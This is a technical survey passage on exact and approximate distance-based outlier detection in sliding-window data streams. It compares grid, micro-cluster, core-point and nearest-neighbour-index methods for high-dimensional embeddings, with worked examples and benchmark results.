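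Knorr and Ng encountered this growth in 1998. The block that must contain all of a point's neighbours has 49 of their smaller cells in two dimensions, 729 in three and 161,051 in five. On two million synthetic records modelled on ice-hockey statistics, their cell method took 254 seconds with three attributes and 607 with four, while a nested loop took 2,332 and 1,421. With five attributes, the nested loop took 1,556 seconds and the cell method took more than 2,147. Part of the reversal comes from the test's design, which gave the nested loop as much memory as the grid used, an amount that increased with the number of dimensions.

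NETS skips empty cells, but to find the cells near a given one, it checks every occupied cell, as Tran and colleagues point out. This is fast when 100,000 points occupy a few hundred cells. If almost every point has its own cell, comparing cells takes about as many steps as comparing points, so the grid saves nothing. The search for nearby cells may account for most of the running time on the electricity and household gas data, where NETS spent 88% and 93% of its time on the cell-level step.

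Points end up alone in their cells because a cell covers less of each point's neighbourhood as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, a cell has 16% of the area of a circle with radius R. In three, it has 4.6% of the volume of a sphere with that radius, and in ten, about 0.0004% of the equivalent volume. If points were spread evenly, a ten-dimensional cell would hold the 51 points needed for K = 50 only where each point had roughly 13 million neighbours. The household gas data have ten dimensions, yet 98.7% of their points are in inlier cells, so the points must be very far from evenly spread. The number of dimensions alone therefore does not determine whether a grid will work.

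Even near-duplicate embeddings can fall into different cells. Suppose two embeddings of 512 numbers are only R/100 apart, with the difference spread equally over all the coordinates. On each coordinate they differ by 1% of a cell side, so a randomly placed grid has a 1% chance of separating them there. They share a cell only if the grid separates them on none of the 512 coordinates, which has a probability of 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%.

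### Filtering on a few coordinates

NETS has a partial remedy for high-dimensional data. It first builds a coarser grid on a few selected coordinates, searches it for outliers, and passes only the remaining points to the full grid. With three coordinates, the side of a cell is 0.58R, compared with 0.13R for all 55 in the forest data, so there are far fewer cells and each holds more points.

The filter works because leaving out coordinates never increases the Euclidean distance between two points. The squared distance is a sum of squared differences, none of them negative. Two points within R of each other on all coordinates are therefore also within R on any three, so the upper bound from the three-coordinate grid is valid for the full data. If that bound is below K, every point in the cell is an outlier.

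The lower bound does not carry over, because six points may share a cell on three coordinates and still be far apart on the other 52. The filter can therefore identify outliers but cannot confirm inliers. Since about 99% of points are inliers in these tests, most points must still go through the full grid. The filter mainly helps by reducing the number of cells and points that later steps search.

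NETS chooses the coordinates by ranking them on a sample of the stream by variance divided by mean, lowest first. It adds coordinates as long as this lowers the estimated number of cells and points the program must visit. It chose 4 of 16 coordinates for the chemical data and 3 of 55 for the forest data. On the chosen coordinates, the fullest quarter of the cells held 90% of the chemical points, up from 42%, and 66% of the forest points, up from 44%. Yoon and colleagues found that the filter cut running time substantially on both data sets and that the chosen coordinates worked better than random ones. The filter gave almost no improvement on the household gas data, where the full grid was already well filled.

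NETS chooses the coordinates once, before the stream starts. Drift can make them a poor choice, which slows NETS down but doesn't make it less accurate, because the distance property holds for any set of coordinates.

The ranking rule is questionable for embeddings. Adding a constant to one coordinate of every vector leaves all distances unchanged but alters the ratio of variance to mean. The ratio is also undefined if the mean is zero, which can happen when a coordinate takes both signs.

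The larger problem, which a better ranking would not solve, is that an embedding's structure may be spread over hundreds of coordinates. Suppose an outlier is 10R from every other point and the squared distance is divided equally among 512 coordinates. On any three of them, the distance is 10R × √(3/512), or about 0.77R, so the filter would count every other point in the window as a possible neighbour of this outlier. Only points more than 13R from the rest would look isolated on three coordinates, and those are easy to find without a special method.

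Sánchez Vinces and Cordeiro (2025), in *Grid-Ordering for Outlier Detection in Massive Data Streams*, suggest reducing the dimensions first, for example with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA rotates the data so that the first few coordinates carry as much of the variance as possible. The rotation preserves every distance, so NETS could filter on the leading coordinates and still give exact results. Discarding the remaining coordinates altogether would shorten distances and could hide outliers that differ only in those coordinates. PCA helps only if a few directions carry most of the variance. If distances between embeddings are all nearly equal, no rotation will produce well-filled cells.

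### Newer grid methods

Sánchez Vinces and Cordeiro's method, GOOST, uses a grid to decide which points to compare. Its cells have side R whatever the number of dimensions, so two neighbours are never more than one cell apart along any axis. But two points in the same cell can be up to R√*d* apart, so sharing a cell doesn't guarantee that they are neighbours, and GOOST has to compute distances. It sorts the points in the window by their cell coordinates, starting with the first coordinate, and cuts the sorted list into blocks, without ever storing the grid. Several machines then compare pairs of blocks in parallel, skipping any pair whose ranges of cells are too far apart to contain neighbours.

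GOOST treats each window as a new data set, so it can't save time by updating incrementally, but its running time hardly depends on the size of the slide. On the forest data with windows of 10,000 points, increasing the slide from 1% of the window to the whole window added at most about 10% to the time. Three earlier parallel methods, including a version of MCOD, were faster than GOOST at the smallest slides but slower at slides of 10% or more. When Sánchez Vinces and Cordeiro enlarged the window, GOOST's time grew almost linearly with window size, while the other three methods' times grew almost quadratically. They did not compare GOOST with NETS.

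GOOST reports an outlier only when the point expires, which is a serious drawback for monitoring because an input that was isolated on arrival is flagged roughly W inputs later. GOOST also changes which points count as outliers. It uses the smallest number of neighbours that a point had in any window, so one sparse window is enough to make the point an outlier. GOOST's agreement with exact-Storm, measured by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 1.

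Other recent work also handles similar points together. Yoon, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple Dynamic Outlier-Detection from a Data Stream by Exploiting Duality of Data*, run many outlier queries on one stream by grouping similar queries as well as similar points. They report speeds more than 200 times those of earlier methods. Their method could help an engineer who does not know which R to choose and wants to try several at once. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *θ-Approximate Outlier Detection Algorithm over Data Stream*, give up exact answers for speed. Their algorithm keeps a summary of regions where points are spread almost evenly, estimates a point's neighbour count from its position relative to those regions, and runs an exact search only when necessary.

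## Grouping points into micro-clusters and around core points

A grid needs coordinates, and its number of cells multiplies with each added dimension. MCOD and CPOD use only the distances between points, so they also work on data without coordinates, such as strings compared by edit distance. The distance must obey the triangle inequality, *d*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *c*) + *d*(*c*, *b*).

Euclidean distance obeys the triangle inequality, but cosine distance, a common choice for embeddings, does not. Cosine distance equals one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so for vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees the two 45-degree steps add up to 0.59, while the direct distance is 1. An engineer can instead scale every embedding to length 1 and use Euclidean distance, which ranks neighbours in the same order. A cosine distance of *t* then corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(2*t*).

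### Micro-clusters

Kontaki and colleagues introduced MCOD (Micro-cluster-based Continuous Outlier Detection) in 2011, in the same paper as DUE. A micro-cluster is a group of at least K + 1 points that lie within R/2 of a fixed centre *c*. By the triangle inequality, any two members *a* and *b* satisfy *d*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *c*) + *d*(*c*, *b*) ≤ R/2 + R/2 = R, so every member has at least K neighbours and is an inlier. MCOD stores only a cluster label for each member, not a list of its neighbours.

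NETS uses the same idea for its inlier cells, but a micro-cluster covers more space. A cell with diagonal R fits inside a ball of radius R/2, and in ten dimensions the ball has about 250 times the cell's volume. Near-duplicates also cause fewer problems than in a grid. If two embeddings are R/100 apart, their distances to any centre differ by at most R/100, so they will usually both be inside a micro-cluster or both outside it.

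MCOD keeps a separate list of points outside all micro-clusters. These points can be inliers or outliers, so MCOD keeps neighbour records and an event queue like DUE's for them.

An unclustered point may have neighbours inside a cluster, but MCOD can rule out most clusters from their centres alone. Suppose an unclustered point *p* has a neighbour *q* in a cluster with centre *c*. Then *d*(*p*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*p*, *q*) + *d*(*q*, *c*) ≤ R + R/2 = 3R/2, so a cluster whose centre is more than 3R/2 from *p* cannot contain a neighbour of *p*. For each unclustered point, MCOD stores the labels of the clusters whose centres are within this distance. When a new point joins a cluster, MCOD compares it only with the unclustered points whose stored labels include that cluster.

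### What happens to a new point

MCOD first finds the cluster centre closest to the new point. There are three possible outcomes:

- If that centre is within R/2, the point joins its cluster.
- Otherwise, if at least K unclustered points lie within R/2 of the new point, it becomes the centre of a new cluster and they become members.
- If neither condition holds, the point joins the unclustered list. MCOD counts its neighbours among the other unclustered points and in the clusters with centres within 3R/2.

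The earlier stream of single numbers, with R = 1 and K = 2, produces all three. A cluster here needs three points within 0.5 of its centre. The four points of slide 1 (1.0, 5.0, 1.4, 5.4) stay unclustered because none has two others within 0.5. In slide 2, 5.8 also stays unclustered, since 5.4 is within 0.5 but 5.0 is 0.8 away. Then 1.2 arrives and becomes the centre of a cluster, because 1.0 and 1.4 are both 0.2 away. The next point, 1.6, joins the cluster because it is 0.4 from the centre.

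The last point, 1.9, is 0.7 from the centre and has no unclustered point within 0.5, so it goes on the list. The centre is within 3R/2 of 1.9, so MCOD compares 1.9 with the cluster's four members. All four are neighbours, so 1.9 is an inlier even though it belongs to no cluster.

### When a cluster loses members

When slide 1 leaves the window, the cluster loses 1.0 and 1.4. Its two remaining members, 1.2 and 1.6, are one short of the minimum. In the version that Tran and colleagues describe in their 2016 comparison, MCOD then dissolves the cluster and processes the remaining members as if they had just arrived, except that it does not add them to their neighbours' counts again.

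The point 1.2 now has no unclustered point within 0.5, so it goes on the list. Next, 1.6 has both 1.2 and 1.9 within 0.5, so it becomes the centre of a new cluster. The new arrival 1.5 joins this cluster. Kontaki and colleagues add new points before checking cluster sizes, so 1.5 joins the old cluster instead, which still has three members and does not dissolve. Both versions report 5.8 as the only outlier.

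The clusters also depend on the order in which points arrive. The new points 8.0, 8.3 and 8.6 remain unclustered because 8.6 arrives last and is 0.6 from 8.0, beyond the limit of 0.5. If 8.3 had arrived last, it would have formed a cluster with the other two, since both are within 0.5 of it. All three are inliers in either case, so the order affects only the amount of computation.

Dissolving a cluster is slow because MCOD has no neighbour records for its members and must build them. To prevent clusters from repeatedly forming and dissolving, Kontaki and colleagues suggest requiring up to 10% more than K nearby points before creating one. Drift is likely to make MCOD slower for the same reason, although its answers remain exact. Clusters dissolve in the region that the stream is leaving, while points in the new region stay unclustered until enough of them have arrived close together.

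### When few points fit into clusters

MCOD saves little when few points have K others within R/2. In the extreme case, every pair of points is more than R/2 apart, so no cluster can form and almost the whole window stays on the unclustered list, even though every point may have plenty of neighbours within R. Ntroumpogiannis, Giannoulis and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* that a small R and a large K can cause this on sparse data.

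Micro-clusters are less likely to form as the number of dimensions *d* grows, because a ball of radius R/2 has only 1/2^*d* of the volume of a ball of radius R. If points were spread evenly in ten dimensions, a point would need about 51,000 neighbours within R to have 50 within R/2. Real data are rarely spread so evenly, but Kontaki and colleagues saw the effect on synthetic uniform data, where MCOD formed hardly any clusters and ran no faster than their method without clusters.

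Their forest-cover tests show how the unclustered list can grow well beyond the number of outliers. With K = 10 and a window of 200,000 points, they varied R to change the share of outliers. MCOD's event queue contains only unclustered points, so its length shows roughly how many inliers the clusters missed:

| Outliers in the window | Unclustered inliers in the queue | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
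| 0.1% | 16,100 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 46,600 | 23% |
| 1% | 65,900 | 33% |
| 3% | 113,300 | 57% |

Maintaining the clusters can also take more time than it saves when windows are small, as Kontaki and colleagues reported for the forest data in their 2015 paper.

A long list of unclustered points slows MCOD down because it compares each point with the rest of the list to find all its neighbours. M_MCOD, a 2019 variant by Tran, Fan and Shahabi, borrows minimal probing from LEAP and stops searching once it has found K neighbours. It still goes through all the cluster centres to place each new point, and it cannot shorten the unclustered list.

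### Core points and their rings

Tran and colleagues designed CPOD (Core Point-based Outlier Detection) in 2021 to speed up the searches that micro-clusters leave over. A core point is a stored point that serves as a landmark. Unlike the centre of a micro-cluster, it needs no minimum number of neighbours, so even an isolated point can be one. Each slide has a set of core points that meets two conditions:

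- Any two core points are more than R apart.
- Every point in the slide is within R of at least one core point.

To build the set, CPOD goes through the new slide point by point, linking each point to a core point within R and reusing core points from earlier slides where possible. If no core point is within R, the point becomes one. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in general. On the seven data sets in Tran and colleagues' tests, CPOD chose between 1.3 and 2 times the minimum number of core points.

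Each core point keeps four lists of the points around it, grouped by distance: up to R/2, from R/2 to R, from R to 3R/2, and from 3R/2 to 2R. CPOD can fill the outer two lists by checking only points linked to core points within 3R, instead of scanning the whole slide. This is because if a point is within 2R of one core point and within R of another, the two core points are at most 3R apart.

The rings make some inliers easy to identify. If the innermost ring holds at least K + 1 points across the whole window, they are all inliers, by the same argument as for a micro-cluster. CPOD searches for neighbours of the remaining points one slide at a time. Let *q* be the point it is searching for, *c* the slide's closest core point to *q*, and *p* any neighbour of *q* in that slide. The search depends on *d*(*q*, *c*):

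- **Up to R/2.** Every point in the innermost ring is at most R/2 + R/2 = R from *q*, so CPOD counts the whole ring without measuring distances. Since *d*(*p*, *c*) ≤ R + R/2, any other neighbours are in the next two rings, and CPOD skips the outermost one.
- **From R/2 to R.** Now *d*(*p*, *c*) can be as large as 2R, so CPOD searches all four rings.
- **From R to 2R.** The rings around *c* may not include every neighbour. But each neighbour *p* is within R of some core point *c*′, and *d*(*q*, *c*′) ≤ *d*(*q*, *p*) + *d*(*p*, *c*′) ≤ 2R. CPOD therefore searches the two inner rings of every core point within 2R of *q*.
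- **More than 2R.** A neighbour would imply a core point within 2R. There is none, so *q* has no neighbours in this slide and CPOD moves on.

For example, let R = 1 and let a slide contain 2.0, 2.3, 2.8, 3.4, 3.9 and 1.6, in that order. The first point, 2.0, becomes a core point and covers 2.3, 2.8 and 1.6. The point 3.4 is 1.4 away from it, so it becomes a second core point and covers 3.9. The rings are:

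| Core point | Up to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6, 2.0, 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 3.4 | 3.4, 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.0, 2.3 | 1.6 |

Searches for four different points from other slides would then proceed as follows, if K is too large for any of them to stop early:

| Point *q* | Distance to closest core point | Counted without comparison | Compared with *q* | Neighbours |
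|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.6, 2.0, 2.3 | 2.8, 3.4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | none | all six points | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | none | 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.8 | 1 |
| 6.0 | 2.6 | none | none | 0 |

CPOD must also measure the distances from *q* to the core points. This adds little work when core points are few, and on the real data sets they averaged less than 1% of the window size. The rings help much less if most distances in the data lie between R/2 and 3R/2. The innermost rings are then almost empty and nearly all points fall into the next two, so CPOD compares most pairs of points.

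### Speed and memory

All the exact methods return the same outliers for the same R, K and windows, so comparisons among them measure time and memory, not whether the flagged points are actually unusual. Toliopoulos and colleagues report that their exact methods are always 100% accurate, but this means only that the output matches the definition of a distance-based outlier.

Cao and colleagues had left MCOD out of their tests of LEAP because they saw no clear advantage over DUE in most cases. When Tran and colleagues ran both on the same machine in 2016, MCOD was the best method in most settings. Their memory bound for MCOD may explain why the results can differ so much. It is proportional to *c*W + (1 − *c*)KW, where *c* is the share of the window in micro-clusters. With K = 50 and 90% of points in micro-clusters, this is 5.9W, compared with 50W for DUE. If no points are in micro-clusters,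 the two bounds are equal.

For the 2021 tests of CPOD, Tran and colleagues used the same seven data sets as Yoon and colleagues had for NETS, with K = 50 and about 1% outliers. CPOD was on average 73 times faster than MCOD, 19 times faster than NETS and 10 times faster than M_MCOD. The gains varied widely:

| Data | Dimensions | Speed-up over MCOD | Speed-up over NETS | Speed-up over M_MCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
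| Synthetic bell curves | 1 | 80 | 1 | 14 |
| Stock trades | 1 | 67 | 1 | 7 |
| Ocean sensors | 3 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Electricity use | 7 | 24 | 17 | 6 |
| Household gas sensors | 10 | 98 | 25 | 7 |
| Chemical sensors | 16 | 201 | 77 | 30 |
| Forest cover | 55 | 25 | 7 | 6 |

Without the chemical data, the three averages fall to 52, 10 and 7. NETS matched CPOD on the one-dimensional data, where a grid works best. M_MCOD was faster than NETS on every data set with more than one dimension, so stopping each search early was enough to make micro-clusters faster than the grid there.

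Tran and colleagues attribute the large gap on the chemical data to a shortage of micro-clusters and inlier cells. CPOD had to search for neighbours of 67% of the new points in that dataset, but needed only 45 distance computations for each. This is fewer than K because points in the innermost rings are known to be neighbours without computing their distances. The 67% isn't a direct measure of how many points MCOD could have clustered, since a point in a dense region also needs a search if it is more than R/2 from the nearest core point.

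Running times also depend on bookkeeping and code. On the stock data, CPOD was 67 times faster than MCOD, although MCOD computed only 2.5 times as many distances. Computing distances would take a larger share of the time for embeddings with several hundred dimensions, so the number of distances may be a better guide than these running times. CPOD computed an average of 0.36 million distances per window across the seven data sets, compared with 1.94 million for NETS, 3.1 million for M_MCOD and 12.3 million for MCOD.

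CPOD's speed requires little extra memory. On average, MCOD's peak memory use was 12% lower than CPOD's, M_MCOD's was 28% higher, and NETS's was about four times as high.

Changing R takes much longer than processing an ordinary slide, because all four methods build their structures around R. On the electricity data, rebuilding at the default R took CPOD 0.6 seconds and MCOD 11 seconds. With R cut to a tenth of the default, CPOD took 21 seconds, M_MCOD 108, NETS 388 and MCOD 545. A monitor that often adjusts R to follow a drifting stream would lose much of the benefit of incremental updates.

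As in the earlier comparisons, no data set has more than 55 dimensions, and the forest data is easier than that number suggests. Forty-four of its columns are yes-or-no indicators that together add at most 2 to a distance, while R is 525, so the distances depend on about ten columns.

### Parallel versions

Toliopoulos and colleagues built pMCOD, a parallel version of MCOD, on Apache Flink, a platform that spreads the processing of a stream over several processors or machines. A point's neighbours may be on a different machine, so pMCOD gives each partition one region of the space, plus copies of all points within R of its border. Each partition can then count every neighbour of its own points without contacting the others.

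Dividing the space with a grid can require up to 2^*d* copies of a point in *d* dimensions, but no more than the number of partitions. A vantage-point tree doesn't need coordinates. It picks a point and splits the data into points within a certain distance of it and points farther away, then splits each part the same way. The grid was faster on the one- and two-dimensional data, and the tree was faster on the three-dimensional data.

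On the stock data, Toliopoulos and colleagues compared pMCOD with the MCOD code from the 2016 study, which they reran on their own four-core machine:

| Window | Slide | MCOD, one machine | pMCOD, one machine | pMCOD, three machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 17 ms | 15 ms | 10 ms |
| 100,000 | 5% | 365 ms | 160 ms | 41 ms |
| 100,000 | 20% | 1,382 ms | 771 ms | 124 ms |
| 100,000 | 50% | 2,731 ms | 1,981 ms | 292 ms |

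The largest speedup was 2.27 times on one machine and 11.12 times on three machines with 18 cores in total. The speedup was small for small windows. For the stock data with a window of 100,000 and 5% slides, three machines made MCOD about 9 times faster, while CPOD was 67 times faster than MCOD on a single machine in Tran and colleagues' tests. The hardware differed, but a better search rule appears to have increased speed more than the extra machines did.

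pMCOD also did better with less machinery. Adding an event queue slowed it by 5–6%, because at about 1% outliers the micro-clusters covered nearly all the inliers and few points were left to schedule.

More dimensions reduced pMCOD's advantage. It took on average more than 50 times as long per slide on five normalised columns of the forest data as on the stock data. On unnormalised forest data, a parallel method that searches slide by slide, as LEAP does, could be faster than pMCOD. When Toliopoulos and colleagues rescaled ten randomly chosen columns to the same spread, pMCOD became about ten times faster and beat the other method. They leave efficient detection in more than three dimensions to future work.

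## Nearest-neighbour indexes that accept insertions and deletions

For embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, a monitor can use a general nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that finds the stored points closest to a given vector. The monitor looks up each new input in the index and flags it if the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour is above R. It then inserts the input and deletes the oldest point. Unlike exact-Storm or MCOD, this method classifies each input on arrival and doesn't revise the result as the window moves.

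### Exhaustive search

The simplest method is exhaustive search, which needs no index and compares the query with every stored vector. A window of 100,000 embeddings with 768 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, takes up 100,000 × 768 × 2 bytes, or about 154 MB. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance between *x* and *y* is 2 − 2*x*·*y*, so the program only needs the inner product *x*·*y*. Each inner product takes 768 multiplications and about as many additions, so searching the whole window takes about 154 million operations per query.

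The program inserts each new point by overwriting the oldest row, which deletes the point stored there. There is no index structure that could degrade, and the answers are exact apart from rounding.

The time per query depends mainly on how fast the processor can read the vectors. At 50 gigabytes per second, an ordinary rate for a server, one pass over the window takes about 3 milliseconds, so the server can answer about 300 queries per second. A data-centre GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second needs less than 0.1 milliseconds. Batching reduces the time per query further, because one pass over the vectors can serve many queries. Producing the embedding usually requires more computation than the search. A language model with 100 million parameters performs roughly 200 million operations for each token (a word or part of a word).

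At this window size, exhaustive search is therefore good enough for most monitors. An index becomes attractive when thousands of inputs arrive per second on a machine without a GPU, or when the stored set is much larger. Ten million such embeddings take up 15 GB, and one pass over them at 50 GB per second takes 0.3 seconds. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) found that their index answered single queries 40 to 63 times as fast as exhaustive search on data with 768 to 1,024 dimensions.

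### Metric trees and k-d trees

An M-tree, which exact-Storm often uses for its range queries, is a tree of nested balls. Each node has a centre *p* and a radius *r* that covers all the points below it. By the triangle inequality, a search for points within R of a query *q* can skip the node if *d*(*q*, *p*) > *r* + R. A new point goes down the tree into the ball that has to grow least to include it, and a full node splits in two. Deleting a point from its leaf is simple, but the balls above it keep their old size unless the program recomputes their radii. Otherwise, as the stream drifts, the balls become large and overlap, so a search can rarely skip them.

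In high dimensions, even fresh balls may be too large to skip. Suppose nearly all distances between embeddings are close to some value D. A ball with more than a few points then has a radius of about D, and its centre is also about D from the query, so *d*(*q*, *p*) is less than *r* + R and the search has to open the ball. Loh and Lee cite proofs that metric trees must examine most of the data in high dimensions. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for tree methods at about 10 dimensions, beyond which they are often slower than a linear scan.

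A k-d tree divides the space one coordinate at a time. Each node holds a point and the index of a coordinate. Points with a smaller value of that coordinate than the node's point go in the left subtree, and the rest go in the right. Barboza, Sabourin and Cruz (2026), in *Online K-d tree for approximate neighborhood search in data streams*, adapt the tree to sliding windows. A new point moves down the tree, one comparison per level, and becomes a leaf. Deletion only marks the point, which stays in place to guide searches. The program rebuilds the tree when it has doubled in size or when 30% of its points are marked.

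A search first goes down the query's side of each split, then visits the other side only if the difference in the split coordinate is small enough for a closer neighbour to be there. With hundreds of coordinates, each contributes a tiny part of the distance, so this test rarely excludes anything. Under Euclidean distance, the test never loses a neighbour if it is applied strictly. The evaluated program missed many neighbours, so it appears to skip more than the test allows.

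Barboza and colleagues used windows of up to 20,000 points, searched for 11 neighbours and compared the results with exhaustive search. With Euclidean distance, the tree found 62% of the true neighbours on average, ranging from 31% to 85% across data sets. It processed 7.7 times as many points per second as exhaustive search on average, but two synthetic streams with very few features account for most of this gain, and the median was 2.4 times. On gas-sensor data with 128 features, the tree processed 212 points per second, against 207 for exhaustive search, and missed 28% of the neighbours.

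Drift may add to the errors. New points always enter at the bottom of a tree whose upper splits fit older data, and Barboza and colleagues suspect that an approximate search reaches them less easily. A monitor needs to find these points to recognise a new kind of input as common.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) assigns vectors to buckets so that close vectors often share one. A common version draws a random vector *w* and records only the sign of *w*·*x*. Two vectors at an angle θ, in degrees, get the same sign with probability 1 − θ/180. The signs for 15 random vectors make a 15-bit bucket number, which two vectors share with probability (1 − θ/180)¹⁵. Since close vectors often miss each other in a single table, the index keeps many tables with different random vectors and collects the contents of the query's bucket in each. With 50 tables, the probabilities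 are:

| Angle between the vectors | Same bucket in one table | Same bucket in at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 42% | almost 100% |
| 30° | 6.5% | 97% |
| 60° | 0.23% | 11% |
| 90° | 0.003% | 0.15% |

If 100,000 stored vectors are at right angles to the query, only about 150 become candidates, and the program computes exact distances for those. Hashing a 768-dimensional query takes 50 × 15 inner products, or just over a million operations.

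In locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), insertion adds a point to one bucket per table, and deletion removes it from the same buckets. No other entry changes, so constant turnover does not in itself degrade the index. But the settings can become outdated as the data changes. If the stream moves into a narrow range of directions, a few buckets fill up and searches slow down, and if it spreads out, neighbours stop sharing buckets. Mastelini (2023), in *Efficient online tree, rule-based and distance-based algorithms*, considers LSH hard to set up for streams for this reason.

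The method in *A Fast kNN-based Approach for Time Sensitive Anomaly Detection over Data Streams* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) stores no vectors. It uses 50 hash tables with 15-bit keys, and each bucket holds only a count of its points, from which old points expire. A point's neighbour count is the average of its 50 bucket counts, and the method flags the point if this average is well below the running mean. On windows of up to 20,000 points, the researchers report that it ran in about a hundredth of the time taken by exact-Storm and MCOD and used a tenth of the memory.

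The count mixes near and far points, though, because it doesn't record distances. By the formula above, 100 stored vectors at 10 degrees from a query add 42 to the query's average count, while 5,000 vectors at 45 degrees add 67. An input with no close neighbours can therefore look better supported than one with a hundred near-duplicates.

### Proximity graphs

Most current vector databases use a graph that links each stored vector to a few dozen others, mostly close ones. A search starts at a fixed entry point and keeps a list of the L vectors found so far that are closest to the query. It repeatedly takes the closest vector on the list whose links it hasn't followed, measures the distance from the query to each linked vector, and updates the list. The search ends when it has followed the links of every vector on the list. A larger L makes it slower and more accurate. HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable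 Small World), the best-known graph index, adds sparse upper layers for long jumps.

To insert a vector, the program searches the index for nearby vectors, links the new vector to some of them, adds links back and removes surplus links. *Slipstream* (2026) reduces the computation this takes when consecutive inputs in a stream are similar, by starting each insertion from good candidates found during earlier insertions.

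Deletion is harder. As Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, explain, each vector stores its outgoing links but not its incoming ones, so the program doesn't know which other vectors point to the one it is deleting. Searches may also have depended on that vector as a bridge to others. There are three common responses:

- **Marking.** The program leaves the vector in the graph and drops it from results. Marked vectors still take up places on the search list, so the search finds fewer live ones.
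- **Periodic clean-up.** *FreshDiskANN* (2021), which presents itself as the first graph index with real-time updates, marks deletions and repairs the graph later in batches. It handled thousands of insertions, deletions and searches per second on over a billion points, with more than 95% of the true five nearest neighbours found.
- **Immediate repair.** The program looks for vectors that point to the deleted one and gives them new links.

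The usual HNSW library marks deleted vectors and reuses their slots for new ones. When it reuses a slot, it chooses new links for the old vector's neighbours. Xiao and colleagues found that this can leave a vector with no incoming links, so no search can reach it. In their test, each round deleted 5% of the SIFT data (image descriptors with 128 numbers) and reinserted the same points. After about 3,000 rounds, 3% to 4% of the points were unreachable. Recall, the share of true nearest neighbours that a search finds, had dropped by about 3%, and a longer search list did not help.

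Those 3,000 rounds replaced the data 150 times. The test also never deleted points that were already unreachable. In a sliding window these points expire too, so fewer should build up.

*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports that insertions repair some of the damage that deletions do to the graph. In its test, which deleted and reinserted 10% of the points ten times, an HNSW graph with no other repair had better recall than one with FreshDiskANN's repair rule. Both this test and Xiao and colleagues' reinserted the same points they had deleted. Under drift, new points fall in other regions, so the gaps left by deletions in the old region may remain.

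Wu, Jin and colleagues' own method, MERIT, runs a short search around the deleted vector to find some of the vectors that point to it. It connects these and the deleted vector's neighbours with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins them all, plus some extra links. Each link also stores the version number of its target. Deletion raises that number, so later searches ignore any old links that the first search missed. The version numbers are important because repair is incomplete. On SIFT, two earlier methods, Wolverine and IP-Vamana, found on average 42% and 66% of the vectors that pointed to a deleted one.

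The difference shows in higher dimensions. After deleting half of a million image descriptors with 960 numbers each, Wu, Jin and colleagues measured:

| Repair method | Recall for 10 neighbours | Queries per second at 93% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wolverine | 89.0% | 333 |
| IP-Vamana | 97.2% | 740 |
| MERIT | 97.2% | 838 |

Each query ran on a single thread and took 1.2 milliseconds, or 838 queries per second. Reading all 500,000 remaining vectors at 32 bits per number would take about 38 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second.

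Updates are fast too. In a sliding-window test on three sets of about a million vectors, MERIT on an HNSW graph took 0.05 to 0.10 milliseconds to replace one vector, averaged over 128 concurrent threads. Recall stayed stable, but the test replaced only 1% of the window per round for 50 rounds, less than one full replacement. *GrAND* (2026), which runs graph indexes on GPUs, also reports stable recall under streaming workloads, while two competing indexes that only mark vectors as deleted lost recall. Disk indexes have similar problems. *Recast* (2026) notes that one of them, IP-DiskANN, must periodically scan the whole index for links to deleted vectors, but a 154 MB window doesn't need a disk index.

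Mastelini designed SWINN for sliding windows. Each point links to its 20 nearest neighbours, and the graph also stores these links in reverse, so the program can immediately find the points that a deletion affects. When the oldest point is removed, points that have lost all their outgoing links get new ones. The search for these new links starts from points that have lost all their incoming links. This helps keep the graph connected.

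On 50,000 random points with 10 features and a window of 5,000, SWINN found 98% of the 10 nearest neighbours and ran 6.2 times as fast as a linear scan. For the single nearest neighbour, recall was only 75%. With a window of 1,000, SWINN was only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. However, the linear scan was slow, taking about 27 milliseconds per point. That is nine times the estimate above, which was for a window 20 times as large and vectors with 77 times as many numbers. SWINN's own 4.4 milliseconds also exceeds that estimate, so an efficient linear scan would probably be faster than this version of SWINN. Mastelini and de Carvalho (2025) list outlier detection with SWINN as future work.

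### Missed neighbours only add alarms

An approximate index that computes true distances to the points it visits and ignores expired ones can err only by missing neighbours. Its count of neighbours within R is therefore never too high. The K-th distance it reports is also never below the true *d*_K, because any K distinct stored points include at least one that is no closer to the query than the true K-th neighbour. With a fixed threshold R, the monitor therefore flags every true outlier, since its *d*_K is above R, but missed neighbours can also cause false alarms.

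Bucket counts without distances, as in Wu, Zhao and colleagues' method, don't have this property. Distances estimated from compressed vectors and indexes that still return expired points don't have it either.

An engineer can use the one-sided error to get exact answers. K neighbours within R prove that a point is an inlier, however the index found them, so only flagged points need a second, exhaustive search. If the index flags 3% of inputs, these checks add about 4.6 million operations per input on average, compared with 154 million for searching exhaustively every time. During a severe shift, when the index flags almost everything, the checks add nearly as many operations as searching exhaustively every time.

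Without the second search, the harm depends on which neighbours the index misses. If it finds each neighbour independently with probability 0.9, the 50th neighbour it reports is roughly the true 56th. Only a point with slightly more than 50 neighbours can then trigger a false alarm. If points are evenly spread in ten dimensions, distance grows with the tenth root of the number of neighbours, so the score is about 1% too high.

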